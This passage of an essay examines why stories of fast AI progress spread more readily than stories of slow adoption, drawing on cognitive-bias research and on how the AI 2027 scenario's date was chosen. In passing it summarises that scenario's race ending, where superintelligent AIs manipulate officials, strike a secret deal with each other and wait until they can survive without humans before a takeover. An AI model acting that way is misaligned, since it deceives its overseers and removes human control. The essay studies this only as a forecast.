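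Neither study compared films about fast progress with films about slow adoption. To show that slow futures are harder to film, researchers would need to know which ideas studios rejected, and a sample of finished films does not contain that information.

### Superintelligence is hard to write about too

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the strongest reason to doubt that fast futures suit storytellers. He popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and the future becomes impossible to predict. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes how writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their careful extrapolations now put it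 in the near future.

A writer cannot think through the plans of a character far more intelligent than the writer. Vinge told the magazine Reason that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Broderick (2012) raises the possibility that there would be no human history left for fiction to portray. If they are right, rapid progress destroys much of a storyteller's material. The hospital group in 2041 is a duller subject, but a writer can imagine its staff's daily work.

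*AI 2027* is a small test of this objection, because its story continues after superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The scenario has five chapters for mid-2025 to the end of 2026, then one for each month of 2027. In the race ending, 2028, 2029 and 2030 get only one chapter each, and the last also covers 2035 in a few sentences. December 2027 gets about 500 words, not counting its notes, while all of 2028 gets about 600, 2029 about 450 and 2030 about 300.

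AI 2027 is most detailed while AI is overtaking humans, and becomes much less detailed once AI is far ahead of them. Scenarios often become vaguer further into the future, but that does not fully explain this pattern. The most detailed year is 2027, although the AI Futures Project considers its forecast for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded.

The later chapters of AI 2027 still contain plenty of numbers, including a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, but they largely leave out the reasoning behind the main decisions. Readers learn the arguments on both sides when the committee discusses Agent-4, but when the US and China agree to end their arms race in 2029, the scenario mentions "much AI-assisted debate" without reporting any of the arguments. Readers also never see any of the extremely persuasive advice that Agent-5 gives in 2028. AI 2027 compares writing about such systems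 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Even the timing of the takeover is loose. When AXRP's host asked why the AI waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent, Lifland said it would want to be sure it could survive without humans, but that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. This is one scenario, and the team may have run out of time or interest, but the loose timing is what Vinge's objection predicts.

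The objection weakens fast stories less than it first appears to, because most of the plot takes place before the wall. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes two months before superintelligence arrives, and in the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. After that, the story relies on motives that readers understand. Agent-5 behaves like a skilled lobbyist, and the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal as two diplomats might. In a later version of his essay, Vinge notes that science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them out of the plot. *AI 2027* keeps them in the plot, but covers their years quickly and describes their effects more than their thoughts. Human extinction also gives the race ending a natural place to stop.

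But Vinge's objection limits how fast a good story can go. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything over the course of 2027. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, it would take about ten weeks, which leaves hardly any time for a leak, an investigation and a committee. At a fifth of the speed, it would take five years, and a rival two months behind would be much less of a threat. Lifland told AXRP that slower versions are plausible but sometimes harder to analyse, and that they feel less pressing because people could deal with them later. Over a single year, the characters have to hurry but still have time to make decisions that matter.

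## Do readers believe, remember and share fast stories more readily?

Readers decide whether to read a story, believe it and share it, and a subject that suits writers may not suit them. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied such reactions, though few of their studies involved AI.

Research on what readers believe, remember and share can show that they prefer stories to arguments, alarming stories to calm ones, or fast stories to slow ones. Only a preference for fast stories would directly explain why stories of rapid AI progress dominate. A general preference for stories favours rapid progress only because more authors have told stories about it than about gradual adoption. A preference for alarming stories favours rapid progress only if stories about it are more alarming than stories about gradual adoption.

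### A detailed story seems likelier than a vague one

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more likely to come true, because two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people regularly break it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In one test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

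People make the same error when they forecast. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some judged an outcome alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates.

| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
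|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers break off relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

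Adding the invasion of Poland to the diplomatic break more than tripled the forecasters' probability estimate. Each forecaster saw only one version, so those who judged the break alone cannot have taken it to mean a break without an invasion, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. The post also applies the finding to futurists who add amazing details to their predictions.

The details seem to work by supplying a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman described a randomly chosen man to 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made the same error when the person over 55 was an unrelated man. *AI 2027* contains many such causal links, including the one between the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote to carry on. Each link makes the race ending easier to believe, even though each added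 event makes the complete story less likely.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each step would have to be about 93% likely for the story to have an even chance of coming true. A reader who takes the steps one at a time and finds each plausible can easily conclude that the whole story is plausible.

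The 11% is the chance of that exact course of events. The ending may be much more likely, because humans could lose control of AI without a theft or a leaked memo. A slow story, such as a ten-step account of how hospitals adopt AI, would have the same 11% chance and would seem just as convincing if its steps were as well connected. The conjunction fallacy therefore makes detailed stories seem more likely than vague expectations, whether the change they describe is fast or slow.

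Tversky and Kahneman mention another bias that may affect judgements of fast and slow futures differently. People who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. They neglect equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. In the ten-step example, each step has only a 20% chance of failing, but there is an 89% chance that at least one fails. If rapid progress needs every step to succeed and any failure leads to a slow future, readers will tend to underrate the slow future.

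Someone who expects rapid progress could make the opposite argument, that AI progress stays slow only if better chips, new methods and automated research all disappoint, since success in any one would speed it up. The bias would then work against the fast story. Deciding which description is right requires knowledge of AI, which experiments on readers cannot provide.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Students who also explained the victory gave similar answers to those who only imagined it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season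 for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record.

The election experiment worked in both directions, so it suggests an advantage for any future people imagine, whether fast or slow. Ease of imagining could even favour slow futures, if readers find it as hard as writers do to picture events after superintelligence.

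Imagining several futures does not cancel out the effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006). Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when only one outcome can happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, which made them less accurate. The exercise misled open-minded specialists most, while experts who trusted a single theory dismissed the odd scenarios and did better.

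Scenario sets could have the same effect on their readers. An official who reads all five of the UK government's scenarios for 2030 may come to overrate the likelihood of every one, including "Slow Burn", but not of a future that the set leaves out, such as very capable AI with limited adoption. The effect Tetlock found therefore makes any future that somebody has written up seem more likely, and it favours fast ones only to the extent that authors write about them more often.

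However, a higher estimate is sometimes justified. The students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of an earthquake, in which case their 2.2% estimate was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. *AI 2027* may do this for readers who had never considered that AI could speed up AI research.

A correction may not completely undo a story's influence. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, gave 1,500 online participants an analyst's verdict on hypothetical companies, sometimes with a short story to support it. In half the cases, they then told participants that the information was about a different company, so the correct response was to ignore it. The verdict alone still moved estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points.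 Roughly a third of the story's extra effect came from people who said it had not influenced them.

The extra effect disappeared when the researchers replaced these clearly favourable or unfavourable stories with neutral ones. This may disadvantage diffusion-led stories if they tend to describe undramatic changes, but a story with a clear message has the advantage whether the message is good or bad.

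Unlike *AI 2027*, the information in the experiment was worthless, but the result suggests that later clarifications have limited effect. The AI Futures Project noted seven months after publication that 2027 was its authors' modal year, which was a much milder correction than telling readers to ignore everything they had read.

### Readers remember stories better than numbers

People also have to remember what they read. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, told participants about three hypothetical products and asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review of each was positive, with a possible bonus for accuracy. For one product, participants received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 reviews were positive. For another, they received a single review with a story, such as one about Justin, who ate stale sushi at a restaurant with a rude waiter.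 For the third, they received no further information. The 985 people in the final sample guessed again a day later.

At first, statistics moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points on average and stories by 18.3. A day later, the effect of statistics had fallen by 73%, to 5.6 points, and the effect of stories by about a third, to 12.3. People correctly remembered which type of information they had received, and whether it was positive or negative, in 61% of cases for stories and 27% for statistics.

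This result shows an advantage for stories over statistics, not necessarily over arguments. *AI as Normal Technology* is an argument, but it contains small stories, and readers may remember the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases long after they forget the four stages of diffusion. In a follow-up experiment, Graeber and colleagues asked people who saw a statistic to imagine a typical review to go with it, and this made the statistic's influence last longer. An essayist can probably get some of the same benefit by attaching an example to each general claim.

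The study gives little support to the idea that people remember alarming stories better, since its participants remembered negative stories about as well as positive ones. Consistency of tone mattered slightly more. Participants remembered 61% of stories with a consistent tone, 55% of those that mixed good and bad, and 49% of neutral ones. If every pace-driven story had a consistent tone and every diffusion-led story were mixed, readers would be about 1.1 times as likely to remember a pace-driven one. That advantage is much smaller than the invented 1.5 per step that produced a selection ratio of about five.

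Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap between stories and statistics mainly to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. People can easily confuse one fraction with another, but are less likely to confuse the story about Justin's sushi with a review of a different product. The gap widened when participants had to keep track of more products. Stories also lost more of their influence when they resembled each other.

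Interference between similar memories could favour slow stories. Someone who has read several accounts of AI companies racing towards superintelligence may mix them up, while a slow story about radiologists and insurers would stand out. But the experiment lasted only a day, and readers of a famous scenario hear about it again from podcasts and friends, so the effect over several years might be quite different.

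### The measured speed of films and books

Some researchers have measured the speed of narratives directly, although they mean something different by speed. Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg (2021), in *How quantifying the shape of stories predicts their success*, divided each text into chunks of roughly equal length. Software turned each chunk into a point in a space with 300 dimensions, where chunks with similar meanings lie close together. They then calculated a text's speed as the average distance from one chunk to the next:

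speed = (sum of the distances between consecutive chunks) ÷ (number of chunks − 1)

By this measure, a text is faster the more it jumps between unrelated subjects, and slower the more it stays on one. Viewers rated faster films and television episodes slightly higher, in samples of 4,118 films and 12,336 episodes. An increase in speed of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much texts differ, went with an extra 0.048 points for films and 0.072 for episodes on a ten-point scale. Among 29,300 academic papers, however, the same increase went with about 12% fewer citations. Toubia and colleagues suggest that jumps between subjects make a text more exciting but also harder to follow.

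Books seem to differ from films, and a written scenario is closer to a book. In a study of 2,348 books, Piper and Toubia (2023) found that the more successful ones covered more distance overall but moved more slowly.

In *The Speed of Stories*, Laurino Dos Santos and Berger (2022) analysed the dialogue of 42,472 films and found that audiences preferred those that started slowly and sped up towards the end. They suggest that viewers need time to get to know the characters and setting before they can enjoy a faster pace.

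This pattern only superficially resembles an intelligence explosion. A film that follows AI through a hospital, a courtroom and a parliament over 15 years could score as fast because its subject keeps changing, while a film about two frantic hours in one AI laboratory could score as slow. All three studies are also correlational, so something else about the faster films may explain their higher ratings. Even if speed was the cause, its effect on films and television was small, and none of these results shows that people prefer fast events to slow ones.

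### Negative words attract clicks

The evidence on headlines is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. Upworthy, a news website, tested different headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, which covered about 105,000 versions and more than 370 million displays. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of displays that led to a click) by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

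The average click-through rate was about 1.5%, so one more negative word attracted roughly four extra clicks per 10,000 displays. Three more would raise clicks by about 7%. This is direct evidence that alarming words attract readers, though the effect is modest and comes from a single website. Price (2023) also warns in *Do negative headlines drive news traffic?* that the data date from 2013 to 2015. Clicks also don't measure sharing, since people often read an article without passing it on.

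Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, used 43,932 headlines from the same archive to study negative words and words about group identity. The two effects add up, so a headline with both kinds of words does better than a headline with only one. A story about an AI race between the US and China offers a threat and two rival nations, but a diffusion-led story about employers using AI to replace older workers also offers a threat and a group. Headline effects can therefore explain why alarming futures get more attention than pleasant ones, but not why the alarming futures people know are mostly fast.

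### Experiments with messages about AI

The experiments that do use AI compare different kinds of danger, and they give little support to the idea that extinction stories distract people from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from the harm it already does. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Even after dramatic warnings, people remained very concerned about present problems. Hoes, quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, said that participants consistently prioritised current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

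These threats depend on how organisations use AI, so they would suit a diffusion-led story. But the experiments measured what worried people after they had seen a message, not which message they would have chosen to read or recommend. An editor with space for one article about AI has to choose whether to cover extinction or unemployment, even though readers can worry about both.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages with 1,063 respondents. They argue that public concern about AI rises when messages describe harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs, troubled relationships and poor mental health. They say that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. Several of the researchers work for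 organisations that run campaigns or advise on communication, and they wanted to find messages that mobilise people, which are not necessarily the ones people enjoy. Millions watched a video about *AI 2027*, but many of them may still worry more about their jobs than about the kind of AI it describes.

Neither of these studies tested how reading *AI 2027* affects people's beliefs, and none of the other experiments described here compared a fast AI story with a slow one of equal quality. The closest comparison is between extinction and everyday harm, but that is a difference in subject, since stories about extinction or job losses can each be fast or slow.

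One of the obstacles that Trippenbach and colleagues list, exponential growth bias, does concern speed, and it suggests that fast stories may be harder to believe. People with this bias underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 2 in a year. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every year will predict 11 after ten years, but if it doubles every year it will reach 1,024. To a reader who expects linear growth, gradual change seems natural and an intelligence explosion seems far-fetched.

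A scenario may get around this difficulty. *AI 2027* covers its most eventful year month by month, so readers never have to accept the whole change at once. If each month seems a reasonable continuation of the last, they may accept an ending they would have rejected as a bare prediction. This could correct their tendency to expect linear change, or it could lead them into the error of the ten-step story, in which each step is likely but all ten together are not.

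## Why can a written scenario run faster than its authors' own forecasts?

The month-by-month timeline in *AI 2027* is faster than its authors' own forecasts. At publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, AI passes that level and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027.

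### How *AI 2027* got its date

Lifland reconstructs both men's forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022 and was still 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly final and publication was two months away. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing about the skills AI still lacked.

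Lifland's forecasts moved towards the scenario while Kokotajlo's moved away from it. When Lifland wrote the first draft, his median forecast was 2038, eleven years later than the scenario's date. It fell to 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 that December and 2031 by publication.

On the day of the launch, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 20% chance of going at least that fast.

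Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust its figures for computing power late in the process. But moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or making the intelligence explosion half as fast, would have meant rewriting much of the story.

In 2026, readers were still arguing about the choice in the comments on *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord about planning for AI when nobody knows how soon it will transform the world. A commenter called Nick found it slightly disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year and would have chosen 2029 or 2030. Nick feared that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point.

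Another commenter, Linch, defended the date by comparing the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months, yet the steps they write out add up to only four. The other two months are a buffer for delays, some of which nobody can predict. The four-month version is a worse forecast, but colleagues can follow and criticise it more easily. Linch also thought it could be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come early, even if it probably won't.

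Lifland replied that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say was better than deciding by committee. He was comfortable with any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, as long as the authors were open about it. He had given some weight to telling people that "things could get crazy very soon", but wasn't sure this had affected the decision. Memetic fitness, meaning how readily an idea spreads, was not an explicit consideration.

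That is one author's recollection, and the word "explicit" leaves open the possibility that he was influenced without noticing. But the record supports his account of where the date came from, since Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 for a year before there was a draft to promote.

### Why the most likely year comes before the median

The team kept its date out of habit and to avoid the work of rewriting. Even after the median forecast had moved later, 2027 could remain the most likely year, because an event expected in three years can come at most three years early but ten or fifty years late. The probability therefore peaks early, and the long tail of late years makes the median later than the peak.

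Forecasters often describe such waiting times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It has a median, *m*, and a spread, σ, which is larger when the forecaster is less certain. Two formulas give the position of the peak:

most likely waiting time = m × exp(−σ²)

chance that the event has happened by then = Φ(−σ)

Here exp(−σ²) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −σ², and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster has a median of 3 years and a spread σ of 0.7. The most likely waiting time is 3 × exp(−0.49), or about 1.8 years, which is early 2027. The chance that the event has happened by then is Φ(−0.7), or 24%. These numbers are an illustration, not the authors' own distribution, but the result is close to Alexander's description of the scenario.

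The next table keeps the median at April 2028 and changes only the spread.

| Spread (σ) | Most likely date | Chance that the event has happened by then | Range with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | End of 2027 | 38% | 2027–2029 |
| 0.7 | Early 2027 | 24% | 2026–2032 |
| 1.0 | Spring 2026 | 16% | 2026–2036 |

If two forecasts have the same median date, the more uncertain one has an earlier most likely date. A writer who always sets her story on the most likely date will therefore write a faster story when she is less certain.

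Real forecasts have this shape too. Ord describes a later distribution of Kokotajlo's that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of AGI by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, found a similar gap between peak and median on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Both had a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

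The most likely time for AGI also depends on the length of the periods the forecaster compares. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of AGI during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. The most likely single year is in the current term, so a story set in that year would have a different president from a story set in the most likely term, which is the next one.

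### Adding up the steps

A scenario describes a series of events, with a wait before each one. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods starts from the date when AI masters a set of research tasks and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap.

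One such gap was making the AI cheap and fast enough. Lifland's median for closing it was 6.9 months, with an 80% chance of between 1 and 48 months. That range extends about 6 months below the median and 41 months above it. The method treats the time needed as lognormal, so by the formula above, the most likely time is only about three weeks.

Adding up the most likely length of every step gives a total that is too short. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12 (the numbers are invented). A writer who picks the more likely length every time gets 15 months, but all five steps go quickly only 8% of the time. The most likely outcome is that two steps are slow, for a total of 33 months, which is also the median. The writer's timetable is less than half that long, even though each choice was reasonable.

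In his criticism of *AI 2027*, Harms warns that always imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. The story's 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's old median, but the planning fallacy may explain why the timetable still looked reasonable to the team after he had changed his mind.

Formal models can have the same weakness. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall forecast was 2030 because he allowed for the models being wrong or incomplete. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2033. Schwarz explained their disagreement in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, while praising the other forecasts. The headline forecast also left out some possible delays by assuming no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown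 or serious supply chain disruption.

### The surprises a story leaves out

Choosing the most likely outcome at every point also removes nearly all surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any one month, so a writer who goes month by month will never include it. If the chance is constant and the months are independent, the probability of no such event over *n* months is 0.97ⁿ.

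| Length of the story | Chance of no extraordinary event | Most likely number of such events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 48% | 0 |
| 5 years | 16% | 1 |
| 15 years | 0.4% | 5 |

Leaving surprises out of a two-year story is defensible, but a 15-year story without them describes a future that almost certainly won't happen. The story of the invented hospital group has this fault, because the group adopts AI between 2026 and 2041 without a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis. Slow stories cover more years, so a smooth plot is less realistic in them than in fast ones. To correct this, a writer has to invent about five upheavals, and readers can call each of them far-fetched.

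Lifland said that his team had tried not to make *AI 2027* "too normal", but had probably still included too few surprises. He also saw a drawback to adding them, because critics can attack any particular surprise as unlikely. Harms, who admired the scenario and shared its authors' fears, called it "unrealistically smooth". He listed events that could disrupt it, such as tariffs on AI chips, a large terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. By his reasoning, adding a few of these would make the story's overall strangeness more realistic, even though its details would be less so.

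*AI 2027* does contain a theft and a leak, but both result from the AI race. Most of Harms's examples of surprises would come from outside the race and could change its speed. He accepts that some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but argues that others, such as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation, could slow it down by much more. His argument is convincing for a story in which superintelligence is less than three years away, because a breakthrough could bring it forward by three years at most.

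Leaving out surprises probably makes stories about the next few years too fast, but it could make stories about the next few decades too slow, because a surprise can bring a distant date forward by decades. By Lifland's rough reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020. A smooth scenario for 2050 written at the start of that year would have seemed far too slow to him by the end of it.

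Even without upheavals, a writer has to invent more for a later date. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the US would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be much as they are now. By 2035, China might lead in chips, a burst bubble might have destroyed some of today's AI companies, and unemployment could be in double digits. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. A writer who moves a story from 2027 to 2035 therefore has to make up a different world for it.

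Limited time also reduced the number of futures the team could show. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that with unlimited time they would have portrayed a spread of possibilities. They settled for two endings. A spread would have shown readers the late dates in the authors' forecasts, which a single timeline cannot do.

### How newspapers compared two different dates

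In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates, and several news outlets reported that the predicted catastrophe had been delayed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the old "most likely year", then compared it with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

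The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared an old modal year with new figures based on medians. The newspapers had also treated the new model's default results as Kokotajlo's view, although the website said those results used Lifland's assumptions. Both mistakes made the delay look longer, the second because Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo.

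| What is compared | April 2025 | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence, in the *Independent* | 2027 (the scenario) | 2034 (the new model) | About 7 years |

The new medians date from January 2026, and the group updated its forecasts again that April. The rows also cover different milestones, so they show only roughly how exaggerated the comparison was. The *Independent* itself put the delay at about three years but didn't explain how this fitted with the dates 2027 and 2034.

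The newspapers were right that the forecasts had changed. The AI Futures Project reported in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one had. The group also accepted some responsibility for the confusion, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The medians were harder to find than the year in the scenario's title.

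Harms had predicted a backlash soon after the scenario came out. He expected people to look back on it as too fast because some unlikely event would have slowed things down, and he wished the authors had put a warning where more readers would see it. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A story set in the single most likely year is especially open to this complaint, because even its authors think the event will probably come later.

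### How much the choice of year explains

If the team had used Kokotajlo's median forecast, the scenario would have been called *AI 2028*, and if it had used Lifland's, perhaps *AI 2031*. The pace of AI progress would still have driven the story in either version, though a few more years might have included another election.

The same statistics apply to adoption. If someone expects hospitals to take 15 years to reorganise around AI, with a spread of 0.7, the most likely time is about nine years. A writer who used that figure would end the story in 2035 instead of 2041, which would make it faster than the writer's own forecast but just as diffusion-led.

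The shift can be larger for very uncertain forecasters than it was for *AI 2027*. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it a 10% chance of arriving within three years. A lognormal distribution that fits both figures peaks around 2030, though the chance that transformative AI has arrived by then is only 14%. Someone with Ord's expectations could therefore sincerely write a scenario in which it arrives around 2030, and readers would probably assume the author expects very rapid progress.

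Choosing the most likely year could even lead a forecaster who expects slow progress to write about rapid progress. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that an intelligence explosion will transform society between 2027 and 2029, at 10% a year. She gives the other 70% to gradual adoption, which could transform society in any of the following 35 years, at 2% a year. She considers the slow future more than twice as likely, but each of the three early years is five times as likely as any later one, so if she starts by choosing the most likely year, she will write about an intelligence explosion.

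This problem does not apply to *AI 2027*, whose authors' later dates were also for AI that automates AI research, or to Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote no dated scenario. A forecaster who is unsure which kind of future to expect can avoid the problem by deciding which is most likely before choosing a year.

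## What do authors, companies and publishers gain from stories of speed?

The *AI 2027* team kept its early date largely to avoid rewriting the story. Other people who expect AI soon may have stronger reasons to publish than those who expect it late, who may see no reason to publish anything. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives five reasons why the public record probably contains too many early dates for human-level AI. A story about an intelligence explosion in the next few years needs an early date, though having one doesn't make a story pace-driven.

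### Five reasons why early dates reach print

People are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google results than "homeopathy doesn't work", although this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Someone who expects AI to arrive at an unremarkable date has nothing surprising to say. This bias favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

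Near dangers also worry people more than distant ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers are probably more interested in a book that predicts the earlier date.

Another bias comes from leaving out predictions that something will not happen by a certain date. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing like a human, before 2030. A dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

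Careful recording can correct that mistake, but it cannot recover predictions that nobody wrote down. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five won't, because their books describe a world without it. The median of all ten expectations is 2050, but the median of the five published ones falls in the 2020s, even though no author has exaggerated. Similarly, a book about hospitals in 2050 won't be counted as a book about AI if its author expects AI to have changed hospitals very little by then.

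The last bias comes from who becomes an expert. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to go into the field, and that the most optimistic are more likely to specialise in AGI. These two groups make most of the public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. AI Impacts concedes that this could be because AGI researchers have seen evidence that others missed.

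### A rough estimate from old data

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys. Most of the biases should be weaker in surveys, because respondents usually agree to take part before seeing the questions, tend to be anonymous, and don't need a striking view to justify answering. The dates predicted in surveys were zero to two decades later than those in statements by similar groups. AI Impacts concluded that public statements are early by less than a decade, but called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and did not try to control for most variables.

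The data are also old and sparse. AI Impacts published its analysis in May 2015 and last updated it in September 2017. The dataset has only 41 statements from 2000 onwards: 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, six by futurists and six by other people. Expectations have changed so much since then that the bias may now be much larger or smaller.

The comparison also misses the bias from selecting optimistic experts, because surveys select them too. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had found targeted AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts put this bias at "roughly decades", assuming that most of the gap between groups came from optimism rather than knowledge.

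An older poll shows the kind of answer that rarely reaches the public. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked experts when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a 2013 forum post, 17 of the 63 chose 20 years or less, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. The largest group therefore named no date, which would make their answer a poor subject for a book. The post suggests that experts who volunteer predictions may differ from those who respond to surveys, but acknowledges having "no real data to confirm this".

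Better surveys now exist. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and checked whether the respondents were unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts repeatedly since June 2025, and one of the first three rounds was about the adoption and social impact of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in those rounds. The institute asks for reasons, so panellists who expect slow change write theirs down. Comparing these surveys with recent public statements would give a much better estimate than the one from 2015.

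### What a company can sell

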